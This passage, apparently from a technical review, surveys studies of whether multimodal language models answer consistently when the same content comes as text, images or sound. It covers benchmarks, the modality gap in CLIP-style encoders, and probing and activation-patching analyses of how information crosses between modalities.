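The scores at both ends of the range need some caution. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's agreement on MMLU was only 2.3%, below the 6% or so expected from three random guesses among four options. The scoring treated badly formatted answers as wrong, so the low score may partly reflect trouble following the instructions. At the top, GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 with its thinking mode off, so both might be more consistent in normal use. The testers also couldn't switch off random variation in GPT-5-mini's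 answers. REST asks each question once in each form, so it can't show how much of the 8.7% disagreement would have appeared between two runs of the same typed question.

### A control with equations

Models may have seen MMLU questions in training, mostly as text. To rule this out, van Sprang and colleagues generated 150 new equation puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model gets clues such as $2A+B=15$ and must find the value of $3B-A+2C$. The puzzles contain only digits, a few letters and basic operators, and 13 of the 15 models transcribed at least 99% of them perfectly.

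GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in both forms on about 92% of the puzzles, so unfamiliar questions didn't make them less consistent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's consistency fell to 69%, and it solved 87% of the puzzles given as text but only 75% of those given as images. The team concludes that models inherently do better with text. The puzzle scores support this only weakly, since six of the 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did better on the images.

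Unreliable reasoning can also look like a difference between modalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 43% of the typed puzzles, 49% of the printed ones and 35% of the mixed ones. If success in one form had been independent of success in another, the model would have solved 7% of the puzzles in all three forms and 81% in at least one, fairly close to the actual 13% and 73%. A model this unreliable might give inconsistent answers almost as often if the typed puzzles were merely reworded, but REST does not include that comparison.

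A harder version of the benchmark, REST+, prints each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten ways, with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's agreement dropped to 67.6%, and the most consistent model, InternVL3-14B, reached 72.1%. Some drop is inevitable when more answers have to match. Low resolution also made the text harder to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94% of the questions perfectly at the highest resolution but 57% at the lowest. It is less clear why most models answered more accurately when the letters were red or yellow instead of black, even on questions they had transcribed correctly.

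### Why a model that can read the question may still fail it

One explanation is that models do less reasoning when the question is an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and analysed more than 4,000 errors. When the question was given only as an image, the models' answers were 5 to 19 times shorter than with text and often skipped the step-by-step working. Calculation errors became more common, but conceptual errors did not.

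The effect was largest in mathematics. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of typed word problems but only 30.7% of the same problems shown as images. It solved 94.8% when it first transcribed the image and then received the transcript as a new question. The model could therefore read the problems and solve them, but it didn't do both well in a single pass. REST prompted models to reason step by step in every form, which may be one reason its accuracy gaps are smaller.

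Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on their own reasoning, pairing the image version of each question with the reasoning the model had written for the typed version. Accuracy on images rose to match or exceed accuracy on text, and the models also improved on benchmarks that the training had not included. The Qwen team used a similar method for spoken questions. If light training on a model's own answers can close a gap, the connection between the modalities must already have been good enough to carry the content, but the model did not routinely reason carefully about it.

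In the same study, GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on MMLU exam questions given as text (92.3%) and as printed images (90.9%). On real documents, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with text to 71.7% with screenshots for Wikipedia pages, but rose from 51.9% to 77.3% for scientific articles. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to the many document images in the models' training data. They also found that the font could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting lowering it most, whereas REST+ found almost no effect from its three fonts. A model's accuracy gap is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the images used.

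Shorter reasoning may not explain everything. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models given conflicting information used a passage differently when it was an image than when it was text, although they could transcribe the image almost completely. Highlighting just the words that contained the answer changed the models' behaviour much more than restyling the whole passage did. The paper concludes that the problem lies in integration, not perception. This is plausible, but a transcription test shows only that a model can extract the words when asked to. The model may process them less thoroughly during a different task.

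Differences between a model's internal vectors for the same content in different forms may also contribute to inconsistent answers. Van Sprang and colleagues took 1,000 samples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and gave open models each photograph, its label as a word and an image of the written label. They averaged the vectors for each input and checked how often the nearest match in another form belonged to the same item. Models with more correct matches tended to have a higher RER. However, the comparison covered at most 11 models, and better models may have both closer vectors and more consistent answers. The team leaves open whether one causes the other. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) argues that comparing whole vectors mixes the parts that carry the answer with parts that don't.

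### Pictures in place of words

An image of printed text is an unusual picture because a model can turn it back into the original words. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words with pictures of the things they name. In one question, they replaced only "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". Of the 42 models tested, 11 answered the typed version of this question correctly but failed the version with pictures.

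The full test has 1,516 MMLU questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. Every model was less accurate with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Among other recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.7 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2 and GPT-5.2 8.5. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a modality gap, though it is not a measure of the distance between vectors. No study in this area has published comparable figures for typed and pictured content for a flagship model from the second half of 2026.

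Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Many of them are also newer and stronger in general, so this comparison could mislead. In a fairer comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, the ordinary version lost 18.4 points and the reasoning version lost 10.9. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step had no reliable effect. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8B model. Short answers are therefore probably not the main cause of the gap, and the advantage of reasoning models may come from their training.

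Among open models without reasoning training, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and compute accounted for about a quarter of the variation between models. These models are not the latest, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in newer ones.

### Recognition or integration?

The added length of the input does not explain the loss. When Hua and colleagues restored the typed words and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within one point of its normal level in all nine models that they tested. They then tried a version in which each picture showed the printed word instead of the thing. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

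| Model | Typed words | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

GPT-5.1 lost only 0.4 points when it had to read words from images, but another 7.3 when it had to recognise pictures of the things instead. In seven of the nine models, at least 72% of the loss came from recognising the pictures. So these models can take information from an image and use it in the middle of a sentence, but have more trouble working out what a natural picture stands for. LLaVA-OV-7B, by contrast, lost almost everything as soon as the words became images, and InternVL3-1B followed the same pattern.

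Some of the pictures are also ambiguous. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, tried to pick the intended meaning of each of 213 pictures from four options and were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Most of their mistakes involved specialised subjects such as virology. Nobody has reported how well people answer the complete questions with pictures, so the models' losses can't be compared with a human score. Unclear pictures could account for a substantial part of the loss for the best models, which lose only 4 to 8 points.

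Even if a model recognises a gas tank in a picture, it might fail to connect the picture with what it knows about gas tanks. *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, POPVQA, in which factual accuracy dropped substantially when a picture replaced a name, even when the model had recognised what the picture showed. A similar check on TokenSwap would have a model name every picture first, then count only the questions where it named them all correctly.

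### Did the selection of questions inflate the gap?

Hua and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to choose the questions. They kept a question only if Gemini answered the typed version correctly, got it wrong when the key words were missing, and got it right again when written captions replaced the pictures. Because all three conditions concern text, the test could include questions that Gemini could solve only in text, but not questions that it could solve only with the pictures.

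Models tend to find the same questions easy, so this filter probably raises other models' scores too, and raises them more on typed questions than on questions with pictures. That would make the gap larger than on a random sample of MMLU questions. Requiring that the replaced words matter widens the gap further, but the requirement is reasonable because a model could ignore irrelevant pictures without losing accuracy.

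As a check, Hua and colleagues rebuilt the test using GPT-5-mini for the last two filtering steps and retested nine models. The models' order stayed the same, but eight of the nine gaps grew. Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, mainly because its score on typed questions rose from 92.5% to 98.3%. Its gap in the original test was therefore the smallest partly because its text score was weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly larger gap but answered more of the questions with pictures correctly. Because the second filter also selected questions by success in text, the check supports the ranking of the models but can't show how large the gap would be without a filter.

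Models also scored 4.6 points higher with AI-generated pictures than with pictures found on the web, which often contain distracting details. This comparison used the 376 questions that had both kinds of picture. The ranking again stayed much the same.

### What training on swapped words changed

The same method can produce training data. Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures in about 117,000 instructions, left the answers unchanged and used them to train Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained a second copy on the same instructions in text only. The gap was 23.2 points without the extra instructions, 26.8 points after training on the text-only version and 16.7 points after training on the version with pictures.

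In a smaller experiment, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on questions with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its accuracy on typed questions barely changed. The gap therefore narrowed because the model got better with pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B showed no noticeable loss of general ability on standard image benchmarks.

After the training, the models' accuracy still depended on the form of the content. Qwen2-VL-7B improved but still lost almost 17 points when pictures replaced words. The effect of training also depended on the kind of image used. Training with natural pictures raised the recognition of photographed words from 90.0% to 92.0%, but training with photographed words did not help with natural pictures, where accuracy went from 44.7% to 43.9%. A model that had learned a general connection between images and text should have improved in both cases.

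### Chess boards, molecules and sheet music

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from four fields in which written and drawn forms are both in everyday use. A chess position can be shown as a line of letters and numbers or a picture of the board, a molecule as a string of symbols or a structural diagram, a tune as a line of letters or sheet music, and a network as a table of connections or a drawing of dots and lines. Software converts one form into the other, and each question can be answered from either form alone. Unlike REST, SEAM requires models to do more than read printed characters from an image.

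The test has 3,200 questions with four options each. GPT-5 scored 80.4% with the written notation and 63.2% with the images, and it gave the same answer in both forms on 62.7% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 had a wider gap, scoring 82.7% with text and 57.8% with images. Only three of the 21 models did better with images, and all three scored between 28% and 36% in both forms, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

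If GPT-5's successes in the two forms had been independent and its wrong answers random, its answers would have matched about 53% of the time. The highest possible agreement, given its accuracy in each form, is about 83%. The actual figure is closer to 53%, so GPT-5's success on a written chess question is only weak evidence that it can solve the same question from the board.

Again, perception explains much of this. Tang and colleagues attribute errors mainly to models misperceiving the images and the tokeniser splitting written notation badly. The second problem affects text, so typed input is not always a clean baseline. One form can also be easier to use than another that contains the same information. A person can often see at once whether a path connects two dots in a drawing, but would need several steps to work this out from a table.

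Hua and colleagues compared the eight models tested on both SEAM and TokenSwap and found almost no relation between their gaps on the two tests (r = −0.028), although the accuracies correlated strongly, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. InternVL2.5-78B, for example, had a gap of 3.4 points on SEAM but 32.0 on TokenSwap, while GPT-4o had gaps of 15.3 and 22.0. This is evidence against a single underlying ability to handle different forms, because models with a large gap on one test should then also have a large gap on the other.

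This is weak evidence that the tests measure different things. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, and some of the models scored so close to guessing on SEAM that they had little accuracy to lose. However, another comparison supports the same conclusion. When Hua and colleagues put the TokenSwap pictures into 73 mathematical word problems, nine models' gaps correlated at 0.98 with their gaps on MMLU. The gap seems to stay stable when the subject changes but the kind of picture doesn't, which fits the idea that it depends more on specific recognition skills than on a general capacity for integration.

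### Adding sound

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *XModBench*, extended the comparison to sound. Each question has a stem and four options, and the test puts them in different modalities. A model might hear a dog bark and choose the matching picture, or see the dog and choose the matching recording. With text, vision and sound there are six combinations, and 10,220 items in each of them make 61,320 questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, and for people:

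| Stem | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision | text | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| text | vision | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| sound | text | 71.0 | 92.4 |
| text | sound | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| vision | sound | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| sound | vision | 58.9 | 91.5 |

Sound was clearly the weakest modality. Gemini's score fell by 27.8 points when the options changed from text to sound with a visual stem, and by 20.9 points when the stem changed from text to sound with visual options. The average loss from one such change was about 24 points for Gemini and, by the same calculation, about 5 points for people. Wang and colleagues report a disparity of 49 points for Gemini because they add the two differences.

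Gemini also scored 8.8 points higher when it matched a picture to written options than when it matched a written description to pictures. Part of this gap may arise because the second task requires it to examine four pictures instead of one. Other errors look more like a missing connection between modalities. For example, after hearing a didgeridoo, Gemini chose the right word but not the right picture.

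The forms in XModBench are less equivalent than those in REST or SEAM. In one task the same singer appears as a name, a portrait or a song, and in another an album cover stands for a genre of music. A model could recognise the voice but not the face because it doesn't know what the singer looks like. People could solve most of the questions in every combination, so information missing from the recordings can't explain most of Gemini's losses. Difficulty with the sounds themselves could explain them. Gemini was also weak on questions about place and direction, averaging 50.1% across all combinations compared with 89.7% for people.

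Wang and colleagues also gave the Gemini models the picture and the sound together, with written options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8%, barely above its 88.6% with the picture alone. Adding the sound lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 85.2% to 79.8%, even though the picture alone had been enough for the higher score.

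## Do modalities stay separate inside the model, and does that matter?

A model might answer a question differently in text and in pictures because it keeps the two in different parts of its internal space. This separation is easy to measure in some models. Whether it does any harm is harder to establish, because a model can use vectors from two distant regions as long as its later calculations connect them.

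Researchers first described the separation in paired encoders such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found all the image vectors in one region and all the text vectors in another. (The lead author, Weixin Liang of Stanford, is not the Liang of the MIT Media Lab who works on synergy.) They named this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

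$$\text{gap}=\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\|$$

In CLIP the distance was 0.82, out of a maximum of 2. Models that pair text with videos, medical images or the amino-acid sequences of proteins had similar gaps.

### What causes the gap?

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the networks' random starting weights, before any training. A deep network with random weights maps almost any input to nearly the same direction, so its outputs fill only a narrow cone. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It averaged 0.99 between pairs of outputs from an untrained image network. Random noise as input also produced a cone. Most of the effect comes from the nonlinear steps between layers, and networks without them showed little of it. Each set of random weights produces a different cone, so the outputs of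 an image encoder and a text encoder start out apart. The same happens with two image encoders that have the same design but different random weights, even when they process the same pictures.

The contrastive loss seemed to preserve this starting gap during training. The loss rose when Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other. This rise depended on the temperature in the loss, which was 0.01 at the end of CLIP's training. Fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, the rise appeared only if two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own.

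The team then trained two small versions of CLIP to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the loss. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, and the gap still grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Training can therefore create a gap by itself, though a smaller one.

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the difference between modalities by training two image encoders to match identical pictures. They started with no gap and no mismatched pairs, and trained until the loss reached zero. A simple classifier could then tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced a vector. They concluded that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. However, the distance between the two means was only 0.06, which a classifier can detect in 512 dimensions. The distance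 in CLIP is 0.82, so the experiment leaves most of CLIP's gap unexplained.

Another explanation is that captions contain less information than images. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out the breed, the weather and the people in the background. The image encoder has no way to determine which details the caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's vector exactly. The loss can then fall further only if training pushes mismatched pairs apart. Because the loss compares images only with texts, one way to do that is to push all images away from all texts.

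Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested this idea with pictures of digits that varied in thickness, colour, size and other attributes. Each caption named the digit and a chosen number of its attributes, while the pictures stayed the same. The gap narrowed as the captions named more attributes. With complete captions, training closed even a large starting gap, which is strong evidence against narrow cones as the main cause. The team also trained three CLIP models on web pictures with whole, half or quarter captions, and the gap was smaller with more complete captions.

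Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that the gap vanishes if training reaches the lowest possible loss, even when each modality remains inside a cone. But if images and texts occupy different subspaces (flat slices of the space with fewer dimensions than the whole), the gap shrinks only to the smallest possible angle between those subspaces. They found that CLIP's vectors collapse into partly different subspaces, and they call this collapse the true origin of the gap.

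This contradicts Fahim and colleagues' conclusion about the loss, but less than it seems to, because Yi and colleagues measure the angle between the means, which almost coincided in Fahim and colleagues' experiment. The proofs also assume unlimited data and idealised distributions, and they don't explain why the encoders collapse into different subspaces. Incomplete captions could be the reason, since an image encoder needs some dimensions for details missing from the captions.

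*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper reports that features active in only one modality fully account for the gap, while features active in both carry all of the match between images and captions. The method gives the autoencoder a small reward for using the same features for a picture and its caption. In tests on artificial data, this reward helped the autoencoder find existing shared features without creating false ones, which suggests that the reward did not build in the result.

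### Why a gap need not hurt

A toy example shows how two modalities can be far apart without any loss of accuracy. Suppose every image vector has the form $(u,c)$ and every text vector the form $(v,-c)$. The parts $u$ and $v$ hold the content, and $c$ is a fixed number that differs only in sign between the modalities. The score for an image and a text is then

$$(u,c)\cdot(v,-c)=u\cdot v-c^2$$

Let $c=0.4$, and let $u\cdot v$ be 0.6 for the right caption and 0.3 for a wrong one. Subtracting $c^2=0.16$ from each gives scores of 0.44 and 0.14, so the right caption still scores 0.3 higher. Every score falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The contrastive loss doesn't change either, because the factor $e^{-c^2/\tau}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If $u$ and $v$ average to zero, the distance between the means is $2c=0.8$, about as wide as the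 gap in CLIP.

The gap does matter if a system compares vectors within and across modalities at once. Suppose someone types a query to search a collection of photographs and articles. The query and an article share the same $-c$, so their score is $v\cdot v'+c^2$. An unrelated article with a content score of 0.3 gets 0.46 and ranks above the right photograph, which gets 0.44.

CLIP only partly resembles the toy example. Schrodi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the gap lies at right angles to the directions in which image and text vectors vary, as it does in the example. But they also found that in the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap, the values vary widely within one modality and hardly at all in the other. If $c$ varies between pictures but not between texts, that variation can change the ranking of pictures for one caption but not the ranking of captions for one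 picture.

### What happens when researchers close the gap?

Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors to widen or narrow the gap between them, and measured accuracy on several tasks. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) from 90.1% to 90.8%. These are the best results from a range of shifts, so they would look like improvements even if the gap had no consistent effect. Widening the gap also made CLIP slightly less likely to assign offensive labels to photographs of people.

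Schrodi and colleagues found that, across 98 paired-encoder models, those with wider gaps between modalities performed slightly better. Model size and vector size explained this, and once the team controlled for both, narrower gaps correlated with better performance. Narrower gaps may not be the cause, since more informative captions could both narrow the gap and teach the model more.

Yi and colleagues compared ways of closing the gap in an already trained CLIP model. The table gives the angle between the mean image and text vectors, followed by image classification accuracy. ImageNet has photographs in a thousand classes.

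| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.7°, 89.0% | 71.0°, 63.3% |
| Shift the vectors together | 7.0°, 81.0% | 51.7°, 60.4% |
| Delete the dimensions that differ most | 72.5°, 14.9% | 69.7°, 49.5% |
| Keep only the shared subspace | 5.4°, 86.4% | 50.4°, 62.5% |

The method in the last row, which the team derived from its proofs, nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. None of the methods improved on the original. If the gap had been reducing CLIP's accuracy on these tasks, at least the mildest method should have raised it. Dhimoïla and colleagues also report that removing the single-modality features eliminated the gap without harming performance.

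Further training has produced some gains. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two extra loss terms, one to pull matching pairs together and one to spread the vectors more evenly. In a version with 128 dimensions, the gap between image and text vectors fell from 0.66 to 0.08. Average accuracy on five image-classification tests rose, and the largest gain, from 42% to 48%, was on a set of 102 object classes. However, the share of photographs for which the model found the right caption fell from 28% to 26%. The extra terms also spread the vectors out, so the gains may have come from that rather than from the narrower gap.

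Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) found more consistent benefits in a medical study, *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*. They shifted the vectors of four models on eight datasets, including chest X-rays with radiology reports and retinal photographs with patient data, then trained a classifier on each image vector and text vector side by side. Narrowing the gap improved results throughout, but closing it completely sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, especially for medical models on the retinal photographs.

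It is doubtful that closeness caused the gains, because the classifier gives image and text vectors separate weights and never compares the two. Shifting all the vectors of one modality by the same amount should make no difference, since the classifier can compensate by adjusting its constant term. The gains may have come instead from the rescaling after the shift, or from easier training.

### Reading a model's vectors and changing them

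Inside a language-model backbone, the distance between image and text vectors is even weaker evidence of how the model connects the two than it is in CLIP. Attention compares queries and keys, which the model computes from the vectors with learned matrices, so a text vector and an image vector can lie far apart and still produce a query and key that match closely. To find out how a backbone connects modalities, researchers have to trace which information it contains and which of that information it uses.

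A probe tests what a vector contains. The researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the vector $h$ at some layer and trains a simple classifier on it, for example

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the input was an image, and training sets $w$ and $b$. If the probe works on new inputs, the vector contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

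However, a probe can detect this information even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model's internal vector is $h=(a,m)$, where $m$ is 1 for images and 0 for text, and the model answers "yes" exactly when $a$ is positive. A probe can read the modality from $m$ without error, but changing $m$ never changes the answer.

To test which information a model uses, researchers alter its internal calculations. In attention knockout, they set the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero so that, for example, a word can no longer draw on the image. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. They can also add a vector to shift the model's internal state in a chosen direction. If the model's answer changes, the altered part matters to that answer. But a failure after an intervention can be misleading, because the intervention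 may have put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

### One token as a gateway

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, December 2024) applied these methods to six kinds of model. Two of them, Chameleon and Emu3, learned text and images together from scratch and can generate both. The other four (LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U) build on a pretrained language model.

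Image and text vectors were further apart in Chameleon and Emu3, which learned both modalities together, than in LLaVA. In Chameleon, they stayed almost at right angles at every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.1. In Emu3, the similarity fell from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0 in the last ones, whereas in LLaVA it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Putting text and images into one stream of tokens therefore does not by itself bring their vectors together.

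Information still passes from the image to the text. In these models a special token marks the end of each image, and causal attention lets it gather information from all the image tokens before it. To see which tokens held the picture's content, the team found the 30 nearest neighbours of each token's vector among the vectors for other pictures, and counted how many of those pictures showed the same kind of animal. The share exceeded 40% for Chameleon's end-of-image token and 25% for Emu3's. The ordinary image tokens lost much of this information in the deeper layers. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens kept it, with a share above 40%, while the end-of-image token's share fell below 10%.

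In the middle and final layers of Chameleon, the last image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image, but its vector contained almost no information about what the image showed. Someone relying on attention weights alone would therefore have picked the wrong token as the one carrying the image's content.

Serra and colleagues then used attention knockout on 2,000 examples from each test. They prevented the text from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it:

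| Model | Test | Normal score | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | questions (VQAv2) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | captions (MS-COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | questions (VQAv2) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | captions (MS-COCO) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | questions (VQAv2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | captions (MS-COCO) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

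Chameleon depended on the single token in both tests. Emu3 depended on it for captions, but its score on questions fell more when the text couldn't attend to the ordinary image tokens. The term "narrow gate" therefore suits Chameleon better than Emu3. LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions is suspiciously low, because many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that can't see the picture should guess some of them correctly. The knockout probably disrupted LLaVA's output in other ways.

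Activation patching gave clearer evidence. The team showed a model a picture of one animal, replaced the end-of-image token's vector with the corresponding vector from a picture of another animal, and asked the model to complete the sentence "This animal is a". The second animal became more likely than the first in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same replacement had no effect on LLaVA. A single vector can therefore carry an animal's identity from images to text even in a model whose image and text vectors are almost at right angles. A more detailed question, such as how many people in a crowd are wearing hats, would require a single vector to carry more information, and Serra and colleagues suggest that this narrow connection may limit reasoning.

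The researchers propose that three conditions together produce the gate: the model generates images, it is trained on both modalities from scratch, and its image tokeniser records local detail more than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 meet all three, so the comparison can't show which matters most. Generating images is not enough, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. Further training can also spread the information more widely. When the team fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens and performed almost normally without the end-of-image token.

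### What predicts disagreement and what produces it

*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, from November 2026, examines the point at which a model picks an answer, whereas the narrow-gate study concerns how information reaches the text. It covers three open omni models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5). The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions from XModBench twice, once with a sound and once with a matching picture, and recorded its internal vector just before it chose a letter.

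The researchers first trained a probe to predict which letter the model would choose, whether right or wrong. For four options, such a probe needs only three directions in the model's space, which they call the answer subspace. In the last layer, these directions predicted the model's choice 94% to nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, the probe's prediction matched the model's new choice in about 95% to 99% of cases.

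Next they removed the answer subspace from the vectors and trained a second probe on the rest to predict whether the model would give different answers for the sound and the picture. Its accuracy was between 64% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The answer subspace predicted disagreement less accurately, by 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model and task. Two directions captured most of what the second probe found.

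A fixed offset between the modalities, like the $c$ in the toy example, doesn't explain this result, because an offset that is the same for every question can't indicate which questions will get different answers. The two directions were also almost perpendicular to the direction that separates sound from pictures, and subtracting the average difference between the modalities hardly affected the prediction.

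The researchers then pushed the vectors along each set of directions while the model ran. The strongest push within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Pushes along the directions that predict disagreement changed almost none, and had no more effect than pushes in random directions. For each model and task, the researchers also took 60 questions on which the sound and the picture had led to the same answer. Pushing the answer vector for only one of the two produced disagreement on 77% to 100% of these questions, compared with 5% to 25% when they pushed both in the same way.

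Some of this contrast follows from the method. The answer subspace consists of the directions that best reveal the model's choice, and the researchers aimed each push at the region of another answer. They also scaled each push to the natural spread of values in its subspace. In the case they give figures for, the spread was 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the other, so the push in the answer subspace was almost nine times as long. This scaling is reasonable because it keeps both pushes within the model's normal range, but a much longer push in the other subspace might have had an effect.

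The study does not explain why the two answers diverge. The researchers acknowledge that the predictive directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is. A model that guesses on a hard question will often make two different guesses, however its modalities are connected. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with closer vectors for text and images tend to be more consistent, but the study's result suggests that this closeness may not cause the consistency.

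### Do separately trained models converge?

Two sets of vectors can lie far apart and still have the same internal arrangement, like two copies of a map on opposite walls. In the toy example, the similarity between two images is $u_i\cdot u_j+c^2$, and the similarity between their captions is $v_i\cdot v_j+c^2$. If each image has the same content vector as its caption, the two arrangements match exactly, no matter how large $c$ is.

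The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, holds that as separately trained models improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar to each other. This should happen even if one model learns from text and another from images, because all their data come from the same world. If the hypothesis is right, engineers should be able to join a vision encoder to a language model with little training, because the two models' representations are already arranged in similar ways. LLaVA's simple adapter fits this prediction, but it is only weak evidence because LLaVA's CLIP vision encoder had already learned from captions.

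To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then measured how often a picture's nearest neighbours matched its caption's. Better language models produced more matches, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match. The team left open whether this score reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity.

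Paired encoders should pass such a test more easily, since they train together. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the vectors for each class of object and ranked the other classes by their similarity to it, once for images and once for text. A score of 0 means the two rankings are identical, 1 means they are reversed, and around 0.5 means they are unrelated. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but between 0.50 and 0.51 on three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. Yi and colleagues' method failed to improve CLIP's accuracy, which they likewise attribute to a mismatch in how the image and text vectors are arranged. However, the ranking test gives the order of distant classes as much weight as the order of close ones, and there is little reason to expect a text encoder and an image encoder to agree on distant comparisons, such as whether a teapot is more like a zebra or a bus.

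Gröger, Wen and Brbić drew a related distinction in 2026. They argued that common similarity measures rise with network width and depth, whether or not the models have more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained. The features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found in both modalities are also compatible with such a partial match. Incomplete captions may limit the match. For example, if the captions of two photographs both read "a dog on a beach", a language model cannot learn from them that one shows a poodle in the rain and the other a greyhound at sunset.

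## Do models that can hear use what they hear?

A model's internal vectors can contain information that the model never uses in its answers, and some of the clearest cases involve sound. An omni model may describe a sound that suits the picture even when researchers can identify the actual, different sound from its internal vectors. Many speech models have a related weakness. They respond to the words in a recording but hardly at all to how the speaker says them.

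### A siren out of view

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, illustrate the problem with a video of a street scene. It shows a blue car and a woman walking a dog, but the only sound is the siren of an ambulance off screen. When asked to describe the sights and sounds, the model reports a car engine and a barking dog but no siren. A self-driving car with this weakness could fail to make way for the ambulance.

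The team measured the effect on 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human-written descriptions of their sounds. Half the clips kept their own soundtrack. For the other half, software paired each video with a soundtrack whose description had as little as possible in common with the picture. In one mismatched clip, the video shows a bird on a wire with its beak open, while the soundtrack has a man talking, water running and something tapping. A language model scored each generated description of the sound against the human one. As a check, two graduate students rated 200 of the generated descriptions, and their ratings correlated with the language model's at 0.82.

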